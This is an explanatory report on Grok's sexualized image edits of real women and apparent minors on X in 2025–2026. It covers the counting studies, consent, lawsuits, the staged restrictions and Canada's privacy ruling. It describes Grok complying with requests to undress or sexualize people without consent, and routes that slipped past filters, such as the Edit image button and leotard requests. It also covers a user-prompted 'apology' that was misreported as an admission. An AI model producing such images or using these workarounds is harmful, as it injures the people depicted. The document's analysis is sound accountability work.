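(The Center's own rate also settles a small disagreement about its dates. Engadget gives January 9 as the last day, but three million images come to 190 a minute only over the 11 days that end on January 8.)

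AI Forensics did not publish a total. Multiplying its 53% by the Center's 4.6 million would not give a reliable one, because more than half of the eight days it studied came before the surge, and its sample may not have reflected how much @Grok posted each day.

### Why swimwear counts

The researchers had good reason to count swimwear, although bikinis are ordinary clothing at the beach and including them may seem to inflate the results. Bikini edits were the core of the trend, and the images @Grok posted publicly usually stopped short of nudity. A definition that required nudity would have missed most of the abuse that women across X were complaining about.

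AI Forensics similarly objects in its brief that legal definitions often cover only "sexually explicit" content, although people also use AI to humiliate women by putting them in bikinis or removing Muslim women's hijabs. In both cases, the harm comes from someone else deciding how much of a woman's body the picture shows.

Such a definition also counts pictures that harmed nobody. The Center would count Musk's picture of himself in a bikini as sexualized, and AI Forensics would count it as minimal attire, though the *Times*, which counted only women, would leave it out. A woman's own beach photograph would count if she asked @Grok to change the sky, because the result would still show her in swimwear. The Center acknowledged, according to The Independent, that it could not tell whether the images had already been sexualized before Grok altered them.

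Counting only sexualized pictures also leaves out other kinds of abuse, especially of men. The Centre for Information Resilience collected about 1,600 requests for Grok images over one hour on January 7, and 72% of them concerned women. It classed 98% of the requests about women as sexualized, but only 66% of those about men. Other requests were to make men look fat, infantile or "gross", or to turn them into ethnic caricatures. The 98% can't be compared with the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 65%, because the Centre for Information Resilience had to search by keyword and so mostly found the abuse it was searching for.

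Fontana and colleagues used a different definition, counting a conversation only if the user had explicitly requested intimate imagery of a real person and Grok had produced it. A conversation in which a user asked only for a new sky in a woman's beach photo would not count. About 3% of the 50,041 image conversations they could analyze from February 19 to March 27, 2026, met this definition.

X's restrictions were already in force when the 3% figure was measured, and they probably explain a good part of the drop from 65%, since AI Forensics also found a sharp fall in mid-January using its own category of minimal attire. But the drop doesn't measure their effect, because the 3% figure also uses a much narrower definition. Fontana and colleagues have no earlier sample of their own to compare with, and they say they can't tell whether the abuse had risen or fallen.

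Even a narrow definition requires judgment. Three of the Delft researchers independently labeled the same 200 conversations. On a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect), their agreement was 0.725 on whether the user had asked for intimate imagery and 0.736 on whether Grok had complied. That is good agreement, but they still disagreed about whether some pictures showed a real person, whether the original and the edit showed the same person, and whether the result was intimate.

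### What the studies could not establish about consent

The Center looked only at the finished pictures, not at the original photographs or the requests. It therefore couldn't tell edits of real photographs from images of people Grok had invented from a written description, or determine whether a real person had consented. SpaceDaily reported that the Center did not say how many of the images were made without consent.

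Other accounts assumed that all three million images were non-consensual. One is *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), a summary written by an AI system for the AI incident database of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The page carries a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views, but readers will see the headline first.

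The *Times* faced the same difficulty. Its models could detect a woman in a picture and classify the picture as sexual, but they couldn't determine whether she wanted it made. AI Forensics had requests as well as images, and it found that 97.5% of replies came from someone other than the original poster, which suggests that people rarely edited photos of themselves. But that figure includes questions and other harmless mentions, and the person who posts a photograph isn't always the person in it.

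Fontana and colleagues came closest to measuring consent, by looking at how users referred to the person in the picture. In 57 of their 1,526 confirmed cases, the user wrote in the first person, as if asking for an edit of themselves. The other 1,469, or 96%, were about somebody else. Excluding the 57 lowers their estimate from 3.05% to 2.94% of image conversations, so they give a range.

They call this only a proxy. A man can write "me" under a woman's photograph, and a performer's manager can write "her" with the performer's consent. It is also not safe to apply the 96% to pictures from New Year, when adult creators were also asking @Grok to undress their own photographs for publicity, a wave that had probably passed by February.

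Even an adult creator may have consented to much less than her public pictures suggest. Mikomi, a costume performer who posts erotica, told Bloomberg that some users treated her work as permission to sexualize her in ways she hadn't agreed to. In The Star's reprint, she describes Grok pictures that put her in fetish outfits or contorted her body. One user, knowing that she had survived cancer, asked Grok to make her bald. She had posted a notice refusing consent to AI edits and had blocked Grok, but the pictures kept coming. A researcher who saw only the pictures could easily have mistaken them for her own promotion.

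Some users applied the same reasoning to women who had posted nothing sexual. The Centre for Information Resilience found people responding to edits of a wedding picture and a professional portrait by asking why the woman had posted a photo of herself.

Most of the sexualized edits of real people were probably non-consensual, judging by the complaints, the replies under other people's posts and the wording of the Delft requests. But this evidence isn't enough to estimate how many were. For that, researchers would have to link each picture to its source photograph and to the person who requested the edit, then ask at least a sample of the people shown whether they had consented.

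X could do the linking from its own records, but it has not made this easy for outsiders. In late 2025, Fontana and colleagues requested data on Grok under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on large online platforms, which lets researchers apply for access to public data. X refused, so they used ten accounts of their own, which they acknowledge probably broke X's rules. The Center for Countering Digital Hate had more reason than most to be wary of collecting data from X. Conger and colleagues note that Musk sued it in 2023 over its use of X data in research on hate speech. A court dismissed the suit, but an appeal was still pending when the Center published its count of Grok's images.

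## The pictures of children

On December 28, 2025, a user asked @Grok to undress two young girls in a picture, and the account posted a sexualized image of them. X later suspended the user. The incident became the best-known case involving minors, largely because of text the chatbot generated afterward.

The London Economic reports that another user asked Grok how old the girls looked, and that Grok estimated they were in their early to mid teens. The user asked about the legal consequences of such a picture, then told Grok to write a "heartfelt apology note" explaining what had happened. The note expressed deep regret, put the girls' ages at 12 to 16, called the episode "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter.

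### The chatbot's "apology"

Nobody at xAI seems to have written or approved this note, but many news outlets reported it as an apology or an admission. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* collects examples, including Newsweek's headline that Grok "Apologizes" and CNBC's report that Grok said it was "urgently fixing" the issue. The Daily Beast's headline was that X itself had admitted what Grok made, although the article mentioned that a user had demanded the apology. Most of the coverage left that out, according to Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice*.

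Gizmodo pointed out that a different request could probably have led Grok to defend the pictures. The line about a review happened to be close to the truth, since both companies told the Canadian commissioner that they had begun investigating on December 28, but there is no sign that the chatbot had any information about the investigation. The note isn't good evidence of the girls' ages either, because the ages were Grok's own guess.

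Journalists weren't the only people to misread such posts. Bouchaud objects that most of the content stayed online "despite public acknowledgement of abuse by Grok". Lawyers for three Tennessee teenagers who sued xAI in March 2026 also cite the note as an acknowledgment in their complaint. In a lawsuit, a company's own admission is much stronger evidence than text that any user could have requested.

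### What xAI and X said in their own names

On January 2, Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported finding no official acknowledgment of the images in the feeds of Grok, xAI, X Safety or Musk. xAI answered reporters with its automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies". At least one employee knew of the problem by then. According to the teenagers' complaint, Parsa Tajik, a member of xAI's technical staff, had replied on January 1 to a user who warned that Grok could put children in bikinis.

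Within a few days, a spokesperson for X said that the company removed illegal content, including CSAM, and permanently suspended the accounts responsible. The spokesperson added that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The statement put the responsibility on users and didn't explain why @Grok had fulfilled their requests.

Musk's company gave a fuller answer in November 2026, when Oregon and Virginia sued it. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, quotes a spokesperson calling sexual content involving minors "abhorrent". The company acknowledged that "bad actors" had found ways to misuse Grok Imagine earlier in the year. It said they had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" and that it had acted promptly to tighten the protections.

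That description may fit some private users of Grok, but it doesn't fit the examples Bouchaud documented on X, in which people openly asked @Grok for sexualized pictures of a teenager and @Grok complied every time.

### How minors' photos were drawn in

A few of the 30 pictures that Bouchaud picked out by hand appeared to show children under five. Most of the others involved teenagers, nearly all of them girls, who had posted pictures of themselves and asked @Grok for a harmless edit. Other users, apparently men, then replied with requests to sexualize or degrade the teenagers. All of Bouchaud's examples of such requests come from the replies under a single post, so they are better evidence of how this happened than of how common it was.

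The teenager's request may have made her a target, because it showed everyone reading the thread that @Grok would edit that photograph. The requests in the thread did not require the Edit image button.

Photographs that were never on X were also at risk, often from people the child knew. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes a separate suit in which a woman alleges that her father used Grok to alter pictures of her as a minor. He did not share the results on X, so no study of @Grok's posts could have found them. She learned of them only after his arrest in February 2026.

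### Judging age from a picture

All the published counts of children rely on a person's or a model's estimate of age from appearance, because neither AI Forensics nor the Center for Countering Digital Hate had dates of birth. Even Bouchaud's 30 pictures may include some adults, since he describes the people in them as "young, sometimes very young, women/girls".

AI editing makes the judgment harder. Grok keeps the face but invents much of the body, so a 15-year-old can come out looking like an adult, and an adult can come out looking younger. A reviewer could sometimes settle the question by tracing the original photograph and finding out who was in it, but the Center examined only the finished pictures. (A picture made entirely from text has no real person behind it, so apparent age is all there is to judge.)

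Grok also had to judge whether someone was underage before it answered a request. The teenagers' complaint quotes instructions for Grok 4, published by xAI in November 2025, that told the model to assume good intent and not to treat words suggesting youth as proof that someone was underage. Other instructions prohibited child sexual abuse material, including fictional depictions. Giving users the benefit of the doubt is reasonable when a chatbot is writing fiction, but a wrong guess about a photograph harms a real child. It is unclear whether these instructions also applied to image editing.

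### When a picture is illegal

Neither study determined how many of the images were illegal. Bouchaud explicitly makes no legal assessment, and the Center's estimate of about 23,000 covers all sexualized images that appear to show children.

US federal law, as the teenagers' complaint quotes it, defines child pornography as a visual depiction of "sexually explicit conduct" that meets one of three conditions:

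- Its production involved a real minor engaging in that conduct.
- It is a computer-generated image indistinguishable from one of a minor doing so.
- Someone altered it so that an identifiable minor appears to be doing so.

"Sexually explicit conduct" includes a "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals, and the complaint relies on this category. Under this definition, an ordinary picture of a child in a swimsuit isn't CSAM, but a sexualized one might be, depending on what it shows and how a court interprets it. Grok's answer to the user who asked about the law used a broader definition, which counted AI images of minors "in sexualized contexts" as CSAM.

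The federal definition also covers altered childhood photographs of people who are now adults, because an "identifiable minor" includes anyone who was a minor in the original picture.

Only some of Grok's pictures of children were illegal under British law. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, is one of the few organizations in the world allowed to search proactively for child abuse material. Carroll (2026) reports in *Illegal child abuse material generated by X's artificial intelligence Grok* that for days, people had been sending the IWF pictures from Grok that didn't cross the legal threshold.

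### What the Internet Watch Foundation found

On January 7, the foundation announced that it had found pictures that crossed the threshold. Users of a dark web forum boasted of making sexualized and topless images of girls aged 11 to 13 with Grok Imagine, according to The Guardian's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026). The foundation's analysts considered the images CSAM under UK law. They placed the images in Category C, the least severe British category, as Vallance reported in *Elon Musk's Grok AI appears to have made child sexual imagery*.

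The foundation had found nothing so clearly illegal from the Grok chatbot on X, according to Bloomberg Law's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk's Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026). Grok Imagine was the name of both the model behind @Grok and the tool in the Grok app. The forum's users most likely used standalone Grok, since they had good reason to work in private. The foundation's only evidence that they had used Grok at all was their own claim, and it said only that the images "appear" to come from Grok. Somebody later used the material to create more extreme content, according to MLex's *X's Grok linked to child sexual imagery, Internet Watch Foundation says* (2026).

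Other evidence also suggests that the private output was worse. The teenagers' complaint cites WIRED's report on a researcher who reviewed 800 archived links to pictures and videos from Grok Imagine. Slightly under 10% appeared to contain CSAM. The complaint gets some figures wrong, such as the size of the Center's sample, which it gives as 200,000 images instead of 20,000. The links are not a random sample, so the percentage can't be applied to everything people made on standalone Grok. The Edit image button also led to standalone Grok, but nobody has publicly traced any of this material to the button.

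### The Tennessee teenagers' lawsuit

The three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in federal court in San José, California, on March 16, 2026. Their complaint alleges that a young man who was friendly with one of them used AI to turn ordinary photographs of them into sexual images. He also had altered pictures of at least 18 other girls, and he traded the teenagers' pictures online. Police arrested him in late December 2025.

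He had used a phone app made by another company. The original complaint, citing the police, alleged that the app ran on Grok and that xAI had profited by selling access to the model. In July the lawyers added Stability AI, which makes the image model Stable Diffusion, as a defendant. The amended complaint states that the app relied on Stability AI's tools, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). The suit is therefore no longer good evidence that Grok made the three teenagers' pictures.

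Two plaintiffs who joined in July have a more direct claim against xAI. One is a woman in her twenties from Wyoming, whose stepfather allegedly used Grok to make about 7,000 explicit images and videos from one photograph of her at about age 11. The other is from Wisconsin. A classmate's adult relative allegedly used Grok to alter a photograph of this plaintiff at 14, according to the two plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser.

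The Wyoming woman's case also concerns how xAI reported abuse. US law requires internet companies to report suspected child exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. The complaint alleges that xAI sent a single report about her, in February 2026. According to Lieff Cabraser, the report included the original photograph but none of the generated images. The firm also says xAI did not answer repeated requests for the man's IP address, which delayed the investigation for weeks.

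The lawyers argue that a model able to make sexual images of adults can't be prevented from making them of children, so a developer has to block both. "Can't" is probably too strong, because filters can stop some requests and check the finished pictures. But a filter that allows sexual images of adults has to tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, and neither software nor people can do that reliably from a picture. Blocking all sexual edits of real people's photographs would avoid this problem and also protect adults.

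The plaintiffs want money and stronger safeguards, and they hope to represent everyone in the United States whose childhood photographs were altered in this way. The July amendment is the latest reported step in the case, and the court does not seem to have ruled on the merits.

Other suits over Grok are easy to confuse with this one. Four other people brought the proposed class action over Grok's deepfakes that KQED describes. In late September, a federal judge in California refused to pause that suit or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Another proposed class action alleges that xAI trained Grok further on its own abusive output, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*.

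### Musk's "literally zero"

On January 14, Musk wrote that he knew of no "naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." His statement covered only naked images that he knew of. Most of the evidence from X doesn't contradict it, because the picture of December 28 showed the girls in sexualized clothing and the two studies mainly counted children in swimwear, underwear or sexual poses. Such images could still be serious abuse.

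The evidence from outside X is much harder to reconcile with Musk's denial. A week earlier, the Internet Watch Foundation had announced that it had found topless images of girls, and WIRED had published the review of archived links. These reports were widely covered, so his statement was at best poorly informed, though he may have missed them, doubted that Grok had made the images, or not counted a topless picture as naked. If the Wyoming and Wisconsin plaintiffs' claims are true, they show that Grok could make such images, but not that Musk knew of any in January.

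xAI had also been sending its own reports to NCMEC. Oregon's complaint, as Silverman describes it, counts more than 135,000 of them from 2025 onward, of which fewer than 13,500 initially contained enough information for investigators to act on. Reports from xAI and X Corp. together rose from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. These figures cover suspected child exploitation of every kind, including material that Grok had no part in making, and the increase could partly reflect closer monitoring. They still suggest that people at the companies had more reason for concern than Musk's post implied.

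On the day of Musk's denial, X's Safety account said that the company removed high-priority content, including CSAM. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that 29 of the 101 sexualized pictures of apparent children in its sample were still in posts on X the next day, at least a week after @Grok had published them. Scaling up the 29 like the Center's other figures gives roughly 4,000 to 9,000 pictures. X may have judged that some of the 29 were not CSAM, or it may never have reviewed them. Some of the other 72 may also have remained accessible, since people could still open Grok's image files directly by URL after the posts were gone.

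## The restrictions of January 2026 and what still got through

X and xAI restricted Grok's image editing in several steps, starting with @Grok, whose images were public. Private editing remained available for longer, including in standalone Grok, where the "Edit image" button sent users.

### What the companies changed, and on which route

On December 28, 2025, X Corp. started its crisis protocol and began working with xAI on the problem. The companies told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they immediately ran "sweeps" for content that might break their rules. They ran more in early January and took action against the users responsible. Because the sweeps could only find existing pictures, they did not stop @Grok from making millions of new ones.

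xAI limited the tool itself only on January 8, eleven days after the protocol began, a delay the commissioner considered too long. It made two changes to @Grok that day. The account stopped generating images for anyone without a paid X Premium subscription, and a new filter was supposed to block sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people. The paywall was the change people noticed. On Friday, January 9, @Grok was telling users that they needed a subscription to generate or edit images, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), which is probably why many accounts date the limit to that day.

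The standalone app still made pictures for free, and Ars Technica found that the paywall didn't block free editing with X's own tools. Someone without a subscription could no longer tag @Grok under a woman's photo, but they could still click "Edit image" on the same photo, have standalone Grok alter it and post the result. Nolan reported that lawmakers and victims called the paywall "insulting" and "not effective". AI Forensics objected that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability".

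By January 14, Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation. California's attorney general opened another that day, and X's Safety account announced a broader restriction. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images of Women*, quotes the announcement, in which X promised to stop @Grok worldwide from editing real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis". The block applied to subscribers too. X added that it and xAI would "geoblock" such pictures, using people's location to block them where they were illegal.

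The announcement left private use unclear, since its geoblock implied that people elsewhere could still make the pictures. The companies went further in their account to the Canadian commissioner, saying that on January 14 they had extended @Grok's filter to Grok on X and standalone Grok for all users. But Conger and colleagues reported on January 22 that the restrictions did not reach Grok's app or website, where people could still make sexual content in private. Both accounts could be partly true if xAI had installed a filter that often failed, as reporters' tests that month suggest.

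xAI later stopped free users from making any images or videos in the Imagine tab of standalone Grok and limited how many they could make in its Chat tab. The commissioner's ruling of June 11 describes these limits as recent but gives no date, so they probably came in the spring. It is unclear which tab's limits applied to edits that people began with the Edit image button, so some free editing may have survived. (The switch that X added to its iPhone app in March was a separate measure.)

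| Date | Change | Where it applied | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 28 | Crisis protocol, with sweeps for content that broke the rules | Existing content | Image editing on every route |
| January 8 | Filter against sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people | @Grok | The button, standalone Grok and Grok on X |
| January 8–9 | Images for paying subscribers only | @Grok | @Grok for subscribers; the button and standalone Grok for everyone |
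| January 14 | Block on editing real people into revealing clothing | @Grok worldwide; the private routes too, according to the companies | Standalone Grok still made such pictures in tests |
| Probably spring 2026 | No free images in the Imagine tab and fewer in the Chat tab | Standalone Grok | Paid use, and some free use in the Chat tab |

xAI also told the commissioner that it had improved its detection of minors and of requests to remove or alter clothing. Its earlier safeguards had included software that checked for particular words, such as "child". It was now testing a system that would take the context of a request into account.

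### How far the public pictures fell

AI Forensics sampled @Grok's pictures again on January 13 and 14. Fewer than 10% showed people in minimal attire, compared with 53% in its sample from the turn of the year. It also found that verified users, whose check mark normally comes with a paid subscription, had made 22% of the images before the paywall and nearly all of them afterward.

Subscribers accounted for 22% of @Grok's output, so the paywall alone would have cut that output by 78% if everyone else had stopped and subscribers had carried on as before. Genevieve Oh's hourly count of sexualized images fell by about 80%. The paywall could therefore explain nearly all of that drop, which suggests that the filter xAI installed on the same day did little at first. Few people seem to have subscribed just to keep making these images, since that would have kept the count higher. This estimate is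 rough because it assumes that subscribers and other users were equally likely to ask for sexualized pictures.

The paywall is a poorer explanation for the fall in the share of pictures showing minimal attire, unless subscribers had always asked for different things than other users did. xAI may have tightened the filter in the days before X announced the block, or people may have lost interest. But Oh's hourly count was still rising on January 7, so interest wasn't obviously fading before the paywall.

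If subscribers made about as many pictures as before, the two changes together mean that by mid-January @Grok was posting about 4% as many pictures of people in minimal attire as before the paywall.

Much of the volume depended on free access. The number of sexualized pictures fell by about four-fifths once non-subscribers had to pay, and Social Media Today also credited the paywall with slowing the flow of such images on X. Subscribers could still tag @Grok under a stranger's photo, and the result still appeared in the thread.

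Publicity and convenience probably mattered too, but the evidence for that is less direct. Anyone shut out by the paywall could have switched to the Edit image button, though publishing the result took an extra step. Some people probably switched, but they don't seem to have replaced the lost volume. Undressing pictures had noticeably declined across X by June, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED investigation.

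X reported a much smaller improvement. In March it told the Canadian commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but it didn't give the totals. X may have been counting different things, since a bikini picture that AI Forensics would include might not have violated X's rules. X issued stricter guidelines to its safety staff on January 16 and 22. If the later count used those guidelines, more pictures would have qualified as violations, and the real fall would have been larger than half.

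### What reporters could still make

Nine reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They gave it fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, telling it that the person shown had not consented. They apparently used Grok in private, since Reuters contrasted their results with @Grok's public output, which had dropped sharply.

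The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests from Reuters reporters for such images between January 14 and 16. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. On January 27 and 28, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests. The compliance rate fell from 82% to 67%, but Reuters couldn't tell whether xAI had changed anything. With so few requests, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

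The later batch is better evidence about the filter, because some of the earlier attempts may have come before xAI extended it to the private routes. Two weeks after the extension, Grok still complied two-thirds of the time. It replied that a request was inappropriate in only seven cases. Other failed attempts got no response, an error message or pictures of different, apparently invented people, so some of them may not have been refusals.

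When the reporters gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama identical or nearly identical requests, all three declined every time, so the requests were probably not too subtle for a chatbot to recognize. The tests don't measure how often ordinary users made such pictures, and the reporters didn't ask for full nudity.

On January 15, according to Harrison Dupré, WIRED, Bellingcat and The Verge reported that standalone Grok was still making photorealistic nude images of real people, including in Britain. On January 19, AI Forensics was still finding pictures from Grok Imagine that appeared to show minors. It reported them to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organization that handles reports of child abuse material.

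@Grok had become more restrictive, but not consistently. Conger and colleagues found that it largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. It also seems to have protected men less well, judging by Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026). The article called X's safeguards "flimsy" because they blocked only the more obvious requests.

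Officials had mostly welcomed X's announcement before these results came out. Ofcom called it a "welcome development", and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok. But California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter on January 16.

### The Delft study of @Grok after the restrictions

From February 19 to March 27, 2026, Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public conversations with @Grok, containing 5.9 million posts. Grok posted a picture in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve and analyze the pictures in 50,041.

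Only 2.5% of the conversations produced a picture. In AI Forensics' sample from the turn of the year, at least a quarter of the posts mentioning @Grok asked for one. The earlier figure includes requests that Grok never fulfilled, and the two groups sampled differently, but the tenfold gap suggests that making pictures had become a much smaller part of what people did with @Grok.

Qwen3.5, an open-source AI model, flagged possible abuse. One person then reviewed the flagged cases and confirmed 1,526 in which Grok had fulfilled an explicit request for intimate imagery of a real person, or 3.05% of the conversations with analyzable pictures. The researchers used a single reviewer to limit how many people had to see the material, so nobody double-checked these decisions.

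The abuse was steady. On most days, confirmed cases made up a low single-digit percentage of the conversations with pictures. The share exceeded 4% on several days and peaked slightly above 6%.

A small group of users was responsible for much of it. The sample included 19,998 people who had asked Grok for an image, and 839 of them (4.2%) had at least one confirmed case. Of those, 170 had more than one and accounted for 857 cases, 56% of the total. The nine most active had 309 cases, about 34 each in five weeks. X told the Canadian commissioner that it suspended people for repeated or egregious violations, but these users had evidently been able to continue for some time. They were probably paying X, since only subscribers could make images with @Grok by then. Fontana and colleagues conclude that restricting such users would reduce the problem but not end it, because the other 669 people had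 one confirmed case each.

The typical request at New Year was to put someone in swimwear, but this appeared in only about 5% of the confirmed cases. Users more often got Grok to make clothing more revealing (60%), change it to a sexualized outfit (54%) or remove some of it (42%), and three-quarters of the conversations combined at least two kinds of change. The block on bikinis may have stopped the most familiar request while others still worked, which would fit what Conger and colleagues saw in January. But Fontana and colleagues have no earlier sample showing how common each request was before.

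Many of these edits can look harmless on their own. Fontana and colleagues therefore recommend that platforms check the original photograph, the request and the finished picture together before publishing anything. A filter that checks only for explicit words or nudity would miss much of the abuse.

About 86% of the cases targeted one person, and 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women. Musk was among the public figures targeted most often.

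The 3% figure is probably too low. The pictures in 1,436 of the sampled conversations were no longer available, perhaps because users or X had deleted them, and these conversations may have included more abuse than the rest. If all of them had been abusive, the share would have been 5.8%. The model may also have missed some cases. The researchers tested it on 200 conversations, half of which it had flagged, and found that it missed very few, but 100 unflagged conversations are too few to measure a miss rate as small as 1%. A 1% miss rate among the roughly 47,400 conversations it had not flagged would mean about 470 more cases. The single reviewer could also have made mistakes in either direction.

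This 3% isn't directly comparable with the 53% and 65% from around New Year, because AI Forensics and the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted pictures by their content, regardless of what the user had asked for. The Delft method would almost certainly have given a figure below 53% at New Year too, but how far below is unknown.

The people making the pictures had also changed, from anyone on X to paying subscribers. All three figures are shares, so they don't show how many pictures there were. If @Grok made far fewer pictures in March than in early January, even an unchanged share would mean far fewer people harmed. The fall from 53% to under 10% that AI Forensics measured is a better guide to how the share changed, because both of its figures use the same category.

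### From April to December 2026

In April, NBC News found dozens of sexual AI images and videos of real people that users had posted on X over the previous month. Some showed women whom Grok had edited into more revealing clothing, according to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group (NCOSE, 2026). X responded that it prohibited using its tools to undress real people. "Dozens" is a minimum, since the Delft sample, from a partly overlapping period, contained over 1,500 cases.

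For its June investigation, WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links to images and videos hosted on Grok's own website and found dozens that were highly sexualized and non-consensual, some of them photorealistic, IBTimes UK reports. They depicted famous women, including the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. xAI and X didn't answer WIRED's questions, but the material soon disappeared from the site, and X took down the related links.

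Grok's website did not show when each item was made, so some of this material may predate the January restrictions, although some of the links had appeared on X only days earlier. Much of it may also have been made without editing a photo, because an image model can often draw a celebrity from a written description. Researchers told WIRED that the new filters seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people. Users on Reddit and deepfake forums were complaining about the tighter moderation, which also suggests it had some effect.

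xAI continued to allow sexual content as such. Its terms of service stated that Grok might generate "sexual situations", and Musk said it was supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans". Under such a policy, the filter has to distinguish real people from invented ones, and any real person it fails to recognize loses that protection. SpaceX acknowledged the risk of "nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" from Grok's more permissive modes in a disclosure to investors in May, when it set aside $530 million for legal liabilities tied to Grok.

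In July, xAI sued a man it accused of using Grok to make sexualized images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). By September, X had reined in Grok but still had child abuse material posted by users, according to the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, which cited investigations by *The New York Times* and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (*Bármit is mond Elon Musk, az X-re átnevezett Twitteren még mindig vannak*).

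Oregon and Virginia filed lawsuits in November alleging that "spicy" mode was built to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). In the companies' latest account of their safeguards, X replied that it had tightened Grok Imagine's protections, which were "designed to refuse any request to generate explicit images of minors or real people". Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, contrasts the statement's serious tone with Musk's jokes in January. The statement also covers less than X's January 14 promise, which included bikinis and other revealing clothing. A bikini picture may not count as explicit, so the November statement doesn't confirm that the January block is still in force.

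Neither company seems to have announced removing the Edit image button. Evidence since the spring comes mainly from journalists' spot checks, because nobody appears to have published a systematic count of @Grok's pictures since the Delft researchers stopped collecting on March 27.

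## Canada's privacy ruling and the question of who made the images

X Corp. and xAI responded to the complaints about Grok mainly by blaming the users who requested the images. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada rejected that defense in its ruling of June 11, 2026. Commissioner Philippe Dufresne, who had opened a complaint against each company on January 15, found that they did not have valid consent to use people's personal information for sexualized deepfakes, and that a reasonable person would not consider that use appropriate.

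Both companies are American, but Canada's privacy law, PIPEDA, covers foreign companies with a "real and substantial connection" to the country, and both have paying subscribers there. The commissioner relied on the companies' written answers and on public sources. He concluded that abusive images existed, which the companies did not deny, but took no position on how many. X Corp. told him that by March 6 it had removed 126 posts containing CSAM or non-consensual intimate imagery after reports from users in Canada. That number depends on what people reported and what X accepted as a violation, so it is a poor measure of how many Canadians were affected.

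### The companies' argument

PIPEDA generally requires an organization to have a person's consent before it collects, uses or discloses information about them. X Corp. and xAI argued that the user did all three when Grok made an image. X Corp. said that a user who tagged @Grok under a photograph had "initiated and determined" what happened to the information in it, because the user had chosen the photograph and written the instruction. xAI made the same argument about Grok's synthetic images in general. The companies concluded that they had no duty to ask the people shown for consent.

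They also argued that people used these tools for "personal" and "artistic" purposes, for which PIPEDA did not require the companies to obtain consent. PIPEDA governs organizations engaged in commercial activity, so it wouldn't normally apply to a private user who used them to undress a stranger in a photo for amusement. If both of the companies' arguments were accepted, nobody would have had a duty under PIPEDA to get consent from the woman in the photograph, though other laws might still apply to the user.

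The companies' position is partly persuasive. They didn't choose the targets, and a firm that sells photo-editing software isn't usually responsible for every picture its customers make. But with Grok, the company receives the photograph, alters it on its own systems and returns the result, whereas a photograph edited on someone's own laptop doesn't have to reach the software's maker.

### The commissioner's reply

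PIPEDA defines personal information as "information about an identifiable individual". The commissioner first found that a deepfake meets this definition even when what it shows is false, because it still appears to be about a particular person.

He then used the companies' privacy policies to show that they handled this information. Under its policy, xAI may collect the images and requests that users enter, including any personal information about other people, along with Grok's output. X Corp.'s policy covers posts and replies. The companies had also developed the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business. X Corp. earns money from advertising and subscriptions, and xAI from subscriptions and from selling developers access to Grok. Although users provided the requests, the companies collected the material and made it possible to turn it into deepfakes.

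The next step was to decide what kind of consent they needed. Under the commissioner's guidelines, an organization must generally get express consent, meaning the person's explicit agreement, in any of three situations:

- The information is sensitive.
- The person would not reasonably expect the use.
- The use leaves a meaningful risk of significant harm.

The commissioner found that all three applied. Sexualized pictures are sensitive by nature, and people who share a vacation photo don't expect a stranger to have it turned into one. The possible harms included damaged reputations, loss of work and sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images. Posting a photo publicly therefore didn't count as consent. The companies had no process for getting consent on any of Grok's three routes, so he concluded that they had broken the law.

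This reasoning could apply to much more than undressing, because a harmless edit also uses information about the person shown. The commissioner limited his investigation to sexualized deepfakes, and PIPEDA lets the form of consent vary with the sensitivity of the information. He therefore didn't settle what consent xAI would need for a harmless edit, such as brightening the sky in a group photo.

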